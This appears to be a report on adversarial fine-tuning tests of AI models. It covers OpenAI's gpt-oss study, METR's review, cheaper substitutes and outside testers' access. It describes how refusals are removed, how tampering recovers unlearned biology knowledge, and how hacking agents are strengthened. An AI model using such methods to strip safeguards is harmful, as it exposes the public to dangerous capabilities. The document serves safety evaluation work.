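Testers need to protect the fine-tuned model, which may be more dangerous than any the developer sells. OpenAI did not release the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned models. A developer testing a closed model should keep few copies of the fine-tuned version and delete them once it no longer needs them to check the result.

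Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts give about a 40% chance. Real attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so repetition helps less than this formula implies. After adjusting for that, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

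### Running the evaluations

OpenAI used four biology evaluations of its own and four from SecureBio. For cybersecurity, it used the professional puzzles and five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain several steps.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Expert baseline | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
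| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | Below o3, clearly above other open-weight models |
| SecureBio's four tests | Virology, pathogens, molecular biology and rare expertise | Varies | About level with o3 on average |
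| Professional hacking puzzles | Breaking into programs and systems | None measured | Below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Multi-step attacks on simulated networks | None measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on the tacit knowledge test. A difference of about one point means little on this test, so the two models performed practically the same.

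The zeros on the cyber ranges are even less informative, because an evaluation can't show whether fine-tuning helped if every model fails every task. Testers can avoid this by counting partial progress. When Meta had four models attack ten practice machines, none took over any of them, but the models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average. Gains are also hard to detect when a model answers nearly everything correctly before training, because it has almost no room to improve.

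These scores describe models from 2025, and later ones do far better at multi-step attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes tests by the UK and US governments in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the whole attack, and the two best did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The attack used a different simulated network from OpenAI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a test of a current frontier model needs much harder tasks than gpt-oss faced.

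### Comparing with baselines

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside those of human experts and other models. For an open release, developers often want to know how much the new model adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). They also compared it with o3, using a helpful-only version for biology and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for cybersecurity.

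The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of the biology evaluations, another open-weight model was already at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the finding that its release added little risk. If a comparison in a safety test is unfair, it should overstate the danger of the model being released.

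The study found that a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than a prompted o3. OpenAI did not give o3 the same training, so the study doesn't show how capable o3 would have become with it, which is what people deciding about closed models need to know.

Comparing a model only with its rivals can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new open-weight model is slightly stronger than the last, every release can look harmless while the series moves towards a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

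DeepSeek combines both kinds of comparison in the policy it published on December 3, 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company sorts models by whether they match the best open-weight model and whether they match the best closed ones. DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model in the top group only if evaluations show that the model's risk is far enough below the level the company considers unacceptable.

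### Deciding whether a threshold is ruled out

Testers can rule out that a model has reached a threshold only if its score after fine-tuning, plus the statistical margin of error and an allowance for what a better attacker might add, is below the score that corresponds to the threshold. For example, if the threshold corresponds to a score of 60, the fine-tuned model scores 50 and the margin of error is 6, the allowance must be less than 4 points.

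OpenAI used a set of 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. For a score near 50%, that gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, if one treats the questions as a random sample of all those the testers might have asked. Removing this uncertainty requires new questions, not repeats of the same ones.

The allowance *g* is harder to estimate. It should be larger if the score was still rising when training stopped, if the scaffold was simple, or if the training data missed important skills. If testers can't justify a value for *g*, they should report that they have not ruled out the threshold.

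OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 instead of using a published threshold score. It had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on almost all the internal evaluations, so OpenAI had reason to think it was below High too. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to people using open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

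The argument is sensible, but it relies on the earlier judgement about o3, which was itself borderline. According to METR, o3 had scored above the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. Readers therefore need to know how OpenAI would have treated a model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI has not published a rule for that.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to examine its methods before it ran the final experiments. METR met the researchers and read an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the fine-tuned o4-mini. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release it.

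OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could propose. Each recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. These limits are reasonable for a company preparing a release, but they rule out advice such as spending three months collecting better training data.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI listed nine as adopted in the gpt-oss model card, but METR counted eight. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and partly addressed the other.

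Some of this advice concerned faults that could have made the test inaccurate. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of that evaluation was found to overestimate models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. METR also wanted training data more like ProtocolQA, since a model not trained on the task might score well below its potential, so OpenAI added protocols with deliberate mistakes to the data. In response to other urgent requests, OpenAI described the attacker it assumed and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

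OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI produced the scores, but not how it used them to reach its verdict.

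METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published text. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked for one substantive edit. It wanted METR to remove a mention, in the discussion of the threshold criteria, of differences between the draft study and the published one, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The edit is small, but it concerns the point on which METR was still dissatisfied. Nothing suggests that the review was dishonest. The review is good evidence that the elicitation improved, but much weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safely below the threshold.

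### Later tests

In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running an adversarial fine-tuning test before release. They also found no standard procedure for such tests. Results can depend heavily on the training settings and the type of attack, and trying every combination would cost too much.

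At least one other developer had reported something similar by then. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on July 31, describes a study that fine-tuned two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to bring out their worst-case capabilities. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) both mention "refusal-suppressed variants" that it used to estimate what each model could do in dangerous fields without its safeguards. The company concluded that neither model added materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

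Neither card mentions training the models to be better at biology or hacking. Going by the cards, the Inkling tests include anti-refusal training but not domain training, and the gpt-oss study is still the only published example of both for a frontier model.

Newer guidance goes further than most developers' practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. It also lists other ways to alter a model that a thorough tester would have to consider, such as merging it with another model. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without the safeguards that run on its servers, but 刘's account of it doesn't mention fine-tuning.

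### What changes for a closed model

OpenAI's trial on o4-mini shows that a developer can run this kind of test on a closed model. The main obstacle for a frontier model is cost. The computing power needed for each training step rises roughly with the number of parameters (weights) the model uses at a time. If a closed model uses ten times as many as gpt-oss-120b, a training run that would cost $1 million for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $10 million. Agents that work on a single task for hours also take much longer to train, because each attempt takes longer to finish and score. Developers can save money by rehearsing on a smaller model. Whether the full test is worth its price depends on what a cheaper test has already shown.

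The gpt-oss verdict was fairly easy to reach because OpenAI could compare the model with a stronger one that it had already judged to be below High. A developer testing its best model usually has no stronger model to compare it with, so it needs an absolute threshold, ideally one it has set and shared with reviewers before seeing the scores.

Outsiders can't repeat the test on a closed model without the developer's help. If OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss badly in its test, anyone with enough skill and computing power can download the weights and get a higher score. The same mistake with a closed model might go unnoticed until someone steals the weights. To make up for some of the missing scrutiny, the developer's report should state the assumed attacker, the amount of training, the model's refusal rates and general ability before and after, and whether scores had levelled off. An outside tester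 might also repeat part of the training on the developer's servers.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning system is probably better than anything most thieves have, so its test result may overstate what they could do. That is acceptable when the test is meant to show that a model stays below a threshold, because if the developer's best effort falls well short, a weaker attacker's effort should too. But if the model crosses the threshold, the developer may be tempted to dismiss the result by arguing that no thief could match its engineers.

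A second run with publicly available training tools and a smaller budget would help settle that dispute. If both versions cross the threshold, the developer has to plan for a wide range of thieves. If only the expensive version does, the main concern is a state or a rival laboratory. A thief could still get further than the developer's best effort, because a state weapons programme may have data that no AI company has, and a thief who keeps the weights can try again as training methods improve.

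## Choosing between a fine-tuning test and a cheaper one

A thorough fine-tuning test of a frontier model could cost millions of dollars, so developers need a way to decide when to run one. There are two main rules. Under the "matching rule", testers give themselves the access they expect attackers to have. Under the "margin rule", they give themselves at least that much access, and preferably more, to allow for attacks nobody has foreseen.

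### Matching the test to the attacker

OpenAI's current framework follows the matching rule. Google DeepMind takes a similar view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which recommends testing with roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make. The company considers more effort than that probably too conservative, but leaves the right amount as an open question. Overestimating a model's danger can lead to safeguards and security that block useful applications and slow development.

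A matched test gives direct evidence about the attackers it imitates, but the rule fails when a developer leaves out some attackers, as OpenAI does with thieves. Even with the same access as attackers, a few testers working for weeks may miss what many thousands of users find over a year, because the testers have less time and ingenuity between them. There are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the universe, so nobody can try them all. The worst behaviour testers find by prompting is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that prompting could produce.

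### Testing beyond the expected attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) defend the margin rule in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by comparing it with safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. Similarly, testers could alter a closed model's weights even if no customer can. If the model remains harmless after that, it will probably remain harmless when people only send it prompts.

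A pass under these conditions is reassuring, but a failure is harder to interpret because the conditions may be much harsher than those the model is expected to face. A closed model that becomes dangerous after a month of training may still be safe to sell through an API.

The engineering comparison also fails because testers don't know how large a margin they are adding. Engineers can measure loads and the strength of steel, but nobody knows how much fine-tuning amounts to twice the strength of a prompting attack. If testers set no limit on the training, almost any capable model will eventually fail, because they can keep adding expert material until it learns the dangerous skill. The danger then comes largely from the material. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues avoided this problem in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) by letting a model improve only through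 its own attempts, with no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model.

Testers who use the margin rule should therefore fix the training budget and data in advance. A failure should lead to a test matched to the likely attackers, not an automatic ban on the product.

### Does fine-tuning reveal what unforeseen prompts would?

The margin rule is useful for closed models only if fine-tuning reveals at least as much as prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 small models derived from Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each had gone through one of eight kinds of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, in this case biology that could help with weapons. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

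The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The unlearning method that did best overall reduced this to 26%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. The best prompting attack raised the score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester who relied on prompting attacks alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

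Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could give a cautious estimate of what prompting attacks can achieve. They compared the better of two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning with the best of the five prompting attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then used a prompting attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, which was a better stand-in for an unforeseen attack because most of the research team couldn't see it. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the models. It therefore usually gave an upper bound on what the prompts achieved, but five exceptions in 65 are too many to treat that bound as guaranteed.

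The evidence on prediction comes mostly from other kinds of tampering. Models that revealed more knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text, or after some of their weights were removed, also tended to reveal more in response to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicts the results of the worst prompting attack raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The share of variation explained (the correlation squared) rose from about 59% to 69%, which is a useful improvement but leaves almost a third unexplained.

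These results give developers a reason to fine-tune a closed model even if no outsider could. If a little fine-tuning brings back an ability that safety training seemed to have removed, the ability is still in the model, and someone may eventually find a prompt that reaches it. The tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading automated prompting attacks, so a limited test like this can cost little to run. Most of the cost of a full malicious fine-tuning test comes from domain training.

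All 65 models in the study came from one small model, and most were successive snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they were much less varied than 65 separately trained models would be. Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine models with different kinds of refusal training, including one trained to comply with every request. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompting attacks.

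The results for the original Llama model, which had not unlearned anything, matter more for frontier models. The best prompting attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%. Brief fine-tuning seems to recover suppressed knowledge well, but this model had little to recover. A developer that already has a good helpful-only model should therefore expect to learn less from a short fine-tuning run than the 64-out-of-65 figure implies. None of these experiments shows what months of domain training would add.

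### Prompting a helpful-only model in a strong scaffold

The most natural substitute for a fine-tuning test is to remove the model's refusals and put more work into the scaffold. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of improving a hacking agent within a budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36. They used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and 36 puzzles from a high school hacking competition.

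The unimproved agent solved 58% of the puzzles on average in a single attempt. The best method raised that score by a relative 40% or more within the budget by having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, without changing its weights. Allowing more attempts, or more steps in each attempt, also helped a good deal.

Fine-tuning the model on just 33 of its own successful solutions also improved its results on puzzles it hadn't seen. But an attacker would first have to collect those solutions and try out different settings, which would use much of a small budget. Longer training also made the model's answers less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

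On this evidence, a tester with little money should improve the scaffold before fine-tuning the model. The comparison is somewhat biased towards prompting, because the improved agent could try a puzzle several times while the baseline had one attempt. Fine-tuning is relatively more valuable when an attacker can't retry freely.

A larger budget could also reverse the ranking, because it would cover domain training as well as a good scaffold. Prompting is a good substitute when the likely attackers have little time or money, provided testers keep adding attempts and steps until the score stops rising. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers show in their risk assessments that the score has stopped rising.

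### Leaving a margin on the score

Another inexpensive option is to act before the score reaches the danger threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level of ability and within a margin below it, so that testers can see when a model is approaching that level. In the notation used earlier, testers clear a model only if *P* + *m* < *T*, where *m* is the margin. To replace a fine-tuning test, *m* has to cover the gain from domain training, *F* − *P*, plus statistical error.

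The margin *m* is hard to choose. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the margin is 10, so a prompted model that scores 45 passes. That would be the right result if domain training added only a few points, as it did on the professional hacking puzzles in the gpt-oss study. But further training by a leading lab added 30 points between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and a similar gain would raise this model's score to 75, well above the threshold. A developer needs at least some fine-tuning results from similar models before it can defend any particular margin.

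Developers don't always explain their safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of published policies, gave one developer only 25% for its account of how it allows for improvements made after a model's main training. The developer mentioned a "safety buffer" but didn't adequately explain which improvements it covered or how the company knew it was large enough. According to the review, the allowance may also need to be larger for reasoning models, because attackers can often get better results from them by using more computing power.

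A margin works best when the model is far below the threshold. If a prompted model scores 15 and the threshold is 60, a gain of 30 points from fine-tuning would still leave it below the threshold. If it scores 45, the result depends almost entirely on the margin testers choose, so they should consider measuring the gain instead.

### Fine-tuning a smaller relative

Testers can save money by doing the domain training on a smaller model from the same family and estimating how the same training would affect the larger one. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for extrapolating across sizes. It studied tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach some level of general ability, when their scores start to climb. After fine-tuning on a task, scores started to climb at a lower level of ability, and more training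 data lowered that level further. The researchers could fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, then extrapolate back to almost none to estimate how capable a larger model would need to be to manage the task with prompting alone.

In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A developer's largest model may use far more than four times the computing power of its smallest, and the tasks were ordinary benchmarks such as school mathematics and general knowledge. More importantly, the method predicts the larger model's prompted score, *P*. A developer could use it as an early warning about its next model, but not to estimate what domain training would add to that model.

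Testing a small model may also understate the danger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares models with and without their safeguards, and finds that the difference in dangerous capability grows with model size in two families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. It measures dangerous capability by multiplying how often a model answers dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that require related knowledge. The trend therefore shows the effect of removing refusals, and part of it may arise because larger models know more.

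A test on a small model could underestimate or overestimate how much a larger model would gain from domain training. The small model may gain less because it lacks the background to use expert material, or more because it has more left to learn. Training two or three sizes in the same way would show which is happening. If the gain shrinks steadily as the models get larger, testers have some reason to skip the full-size test, but if it grows, they have a reason to run it.

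### Treating the threshold as crossed

A developer can also skip estimating *F* and act as if the model were already over the threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after only a few days of new evaluations and some expert assessments.

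Without waiting for more evidence, OpenAI introduced stronger encryption and protection for the weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen material from that test in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. Neither announcement mentions fine-tuning Astra to test its capabilities.

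The precaution was right in this case, and it protected the weights during the weeks when the rating was uncertain. A fine-tuning test could hardly have produced an answer in time to protect them.

The precaution also had drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Some of the delay came from the Hugging Face breach, which involved other models, so it is difficult to tell how much effect the precaution had on its own.

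Assuming a model is dangerous, as a precaution, makes sense when its prompted scores are already close to the threshold, but it would be too expensive to do this for every model that training might improve. Precaution also can't settle whether to publish a model's weights. The developer has to keep them private until it has better evidence, and a fine-tuning test is the most direct way to get it.

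### When prompting has already settled the question

If a model crosses a threshold without fine-tuning, a fine-tuning test can't change that result. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent example. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find.

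Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. So the result alone doesn't prove that the models would succeed against a defended company. But OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical on other evidence, so spending $10 million to show that a fine-tuned Astra could also break into Zero Energy would be a waste.

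Fine-tuning would have been more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. The model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but those failures did not show whether a thief could have trained it to reach the Critical level.

The question could also come up again for Astra if a developer or government set a higher threshold, such as defeating a network with an active security team. Astra still has room to improve. It solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. A fine-tuning test could show how many of the remaining 140 someone with the weights could train Astra to solve.

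### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a closed model has scored below a threshold in prompting tests, and nobody offers a fine-tuning service for it. The developer estimates a 2% chance that the weights will be stolen and a 5% chance that it will later publish them. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that fine-tuning would lift the model over the threshold. All the figures in this example are invented.

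If theft and release are mutually exclusive, the chance that someone outside gets the weights is 2% + 5% = 7%. The chance that this happens and that fine-tuning would lift the model over the threshold is 7% × 20% = 1.4%. If theft and release were independent instead, the result would be 1.38%, so the assumption hardly matters.

| Case | Theft | Later release | Fine-tuning lifts model over threshold | Combined chance |
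|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 5% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Weaker security | 10% | 5% | 20% | 3.0% |
| No release of the weights | 2% | 0% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Release already planned | 2% | 90% | 20% | 18.4% |
| Model far below the threshold | 2% | 5% | 2% | 0.14% |
| Model just below the threshold | 2% | 5% | 60% | 4.2% |

These are not probabilities of a disaster, since a thief may lack the skill to do the training or may never use the result. The calculation also treats the chance of theft as unrelated to the model's abilities. A model that could become very dangerous is probably more attractive to steal, which would make the true figures higher.

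Release plans change the result in this table most, but the testing they call for is also the easiest to postpone. If the developer commits to running a fine-tuning test before any release, the 5% is no longer a reason to test now. That leaves theft, with a combined chance of 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%.

Now suppose that better security would cost $50 million and reduce the chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%, and that a fine-tuning test would cost $10 million. The developer could buy the security without testing, which would reduce the combined chance from 0.4% to 0.1%. Or it could test first and buy the security only if the model crossed the threshold. If the test were perfectly accurate, this would also reduce the combined chance to 0.1%, at an expected cost of $10 million + 0.20 × $50 million = $20 million.

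Testing first is cheaper than automatic precaution if the test costs less than the security spending it is expected to avoid. Here, the expected saving is 0.80 × $50 million = $40 million. If the developer were 90% sure that fine-tuning would lift the model over the threshold, the test could save only $5 million on average, so the developer should skip it and buy the security.

A real test will miss some dangerous models. If it caught only 70% of them, testing first would leave a combined chance of 0.19%, nearly twice the chance left by buying the security straight away. Even a cheap fine-tuning test can therefore be a poor choice if it misses too many dangerous models.

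The developer could also do nothing. Spending $20 million to reduce the chance by 0.3 percentage points is worthwhile only if the average harm from a thief getting such a model, counting thieves who do nothing with it, is more than about $6.7 billion. OpenAI's governance framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At an average of $1 billion, the reduction would be worth $3 million, so the test would not pay for itself. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the average could be far higher, even if very few thieves would try.

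The sum leaves out the value of warning governments and other companies early. Before testing, the developer should write down what it would do about security and release if the model stayed below the threshold, and if it crossed it. If the two plans are the same, the developer would, for its own purposes, do better to spend the money elsewhere, perhaps on protecting the weights.

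## What access outside testers need under each choice

To check a claim about an attacker, outside testers must be able to do what that attacker could do, or closely examine someone else's attempt at it. But anyone who breaks into the testers' systems can use whatever access the testers have, so testers should ask for only the access they need to test the claim.

### Matching access to the attacker

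| Assumed attacker | Model variant | Training rights | Computing power | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Deployed product, all safeguards on | None | Enough for repeated attempts | Days to weeks | System prompt, tools, usage limits |
| User who defeats the safeguards | Helpful-only model, filters off | None | Enough for scores to stop rising | At least 20 business days | Refusal rate, best known scaffold, developer's own scores |
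| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Models on offer, screening on | Same as a customer's | What a customer can buy | Long enough to resubmit rejected jobs | Methods on offer, including private arrangements |
| Thief | Helpful-only version of the strongest model a thief could take | Unfiltered fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | The assumed thief's budget | Months | Training settings that work, earlier fine-tuning results |
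| Downloader | Helpful-only version of the weights due for release | Same as for a thief | Budget of the best-equipped likely user | Months, ending before the release | Same as for a thief, plus the release date |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The figure of 20 business days comes from existing guidance, and the other times are rough estimates.

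Even testers who only prompt a model may need a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test on simulated networks in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model's abilities.

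The bottom two rows are much more demanding. A malicious fine-tuning test is hard to fit into a few weeks, and for a large closed model the computing could cost more than most independent testers can afford. Permission to fine-tune is of little use to them unless the developer or a government also supplies the computing power.

Outside testers may spend much of their budget finding out which training settings suit a model. The developer's engineers already know this and can save testers some of that money by telling them.

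Testers need different access if the developer has chosen a cheaper test. A developer that relies on a safety margin should show testers the fine-tuning results from similar models that justify the size of the margin. If the developer treats the model as over the threshold, nobody needs to estimate what domain training would add. Testers would then be more useful checking how well the developer protects the weights, which requires access to its security systems and staff more than to the model.

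### Results with and without safeguards

For most of these attackers, testers should report how the model performs with its safeguards and without them. Suppose a model completes 2% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards on. If it completes 70% with them off, the safeguards are preventing nearly all the harm, and anyone who defeats them or steals the weights gets a dangerous model. If it completes 3% with them off, the model is probably bad at the tasks, and the test has hardly challenged the safeguards.

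A reader who sees only the 2% can't tell these cases apart. A third score, from a fine-tuned version, would show what domain training adds.

The comparison is fair only if both versions come from the same checkpoint and attempt the same tasks, with the same scaffold and number of attempts. Otherwise, something other than the safeguards may cause part of the difference.

Publishing the score a model gets without safeguards could help criminals choose which models to attack, but the risk is small. They can't learn how to defeat safeguards from a percentage, and most people already assume that the newest models are the most capable. A developer that is still worried could publish a range and give the exact figure to testers and governments.

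Official guidance doesn't go quite this far. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK, the US and Japan, asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. An evaluator could follow that advice and still report only one score. OpenAI wants reports to state how many answers were spoiled by refusals, which would at least warn readers that a low score might not reflect low ability.

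### The three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They use these to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, including helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints | System prompt, topics covered in training, how the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
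| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word | Deployment settings, detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal activity, fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function | Breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

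The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for, and Charnock and colleagues offer their access levels as a definition. The figure of 20 business days comes from the code, which treats it as adequate for most evaluations.

Testers need model access at AL2 to run a malicious fine-tuning test themselves, but a request for "AL2" wouldn't cover exactly what they need. AL2 includes word probabilities, which testers can do without and which Charnock and colleagues warn could help someone work out the model's size and design. It leaves out the scaffold design and the full internal reports, which would help testers but come only at AL3. The levels also don't specify any computing power, and they define fine-tuning as training on the tester's own data, without mentioning reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore grant full AL2 access and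 still leave testers unable to repeat what OpenAI did to gpt-oss.

Charnock and colleagues let developers mix levels of access, so testers can list what they need. Testers should specify the training methods and the computing budget, since "fine-tuning access" could mean anything from training on a hundred example answers to months of reinforcement learning.

The burdens that Charnock and colleagues discuss are mostly staff time and delay. Developers have to set up secure access, supervise it and answer questions, perhaps while preparing a release. A dedicated liaison and standard contract terms would help. A longer test also has a scientific drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

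Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, but their evidence is weaker for fine-tuning than for the rest of the level. They cite OpenAI's 2023 offer of supervised fine-tuning on custom data as a precedent, which doesn't establish that any outside tester has had unfiltered access to fine-tuning. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

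The AI Evaluator Forum, an organisation for independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions for their work in its AEF-1 standard (2025). According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", along with information such as system prompts, internal test results and known vulnerabilities, as relevant. The forum recommends fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model. Like the matching rule, this recommendation doesn't cover attackers who steal the weights, but a tester could reasonably argue that access without fine-tuning isn't "sufficient" if the developer's claim covers stolen weights.

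### Whether deeper access makes theft easier

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it gives thieves another way in. Meta's LLaMA, for example, leaked online in 2023 after the company shared it with approved outside researchers, as Hurel and colleagues describe. Remote access also depends on passwords and keys, which can be stolen. In 2026, contractors needed only a key to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission.

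Meta gave researchers a copy of the weights, but testers can fine-tune a model without it leaving the developer's servers. In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues asked 39 experts about the risks of different kinds of access. They rate a risk as high if the access is a primary means of causing the harm, and medium if it helps but isn't the main means.

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm |
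|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading the weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the model, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall, but for theft they rate it no higher than ordinary prompting, which a rival can use to distil the model. The researchers call these ratings indicative, since they are expert judgements and don't measure how often anything goes wrong. The ratings still suggest that theft is a weak reason to refuse testers fine-tuning, though it is a good reason to keep them from downloading weights.

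The high ratings in the bottom row concern other dangers. An attacker with a tester's credentials might plant a hidden flaw in the model, but that flaw can't reach customers if testers work on a separate copy. Misuse of the fine-tuned model is harder to prevent. Someone who obtained a password for a model that never refuses and has extra training in virology could ask it for help without stealing any weights. Developers are right to worry about this, and it justifies strict controls. Hurel and colleagues' suggestions include hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, logs of every session, and systems from which nobody can export data.

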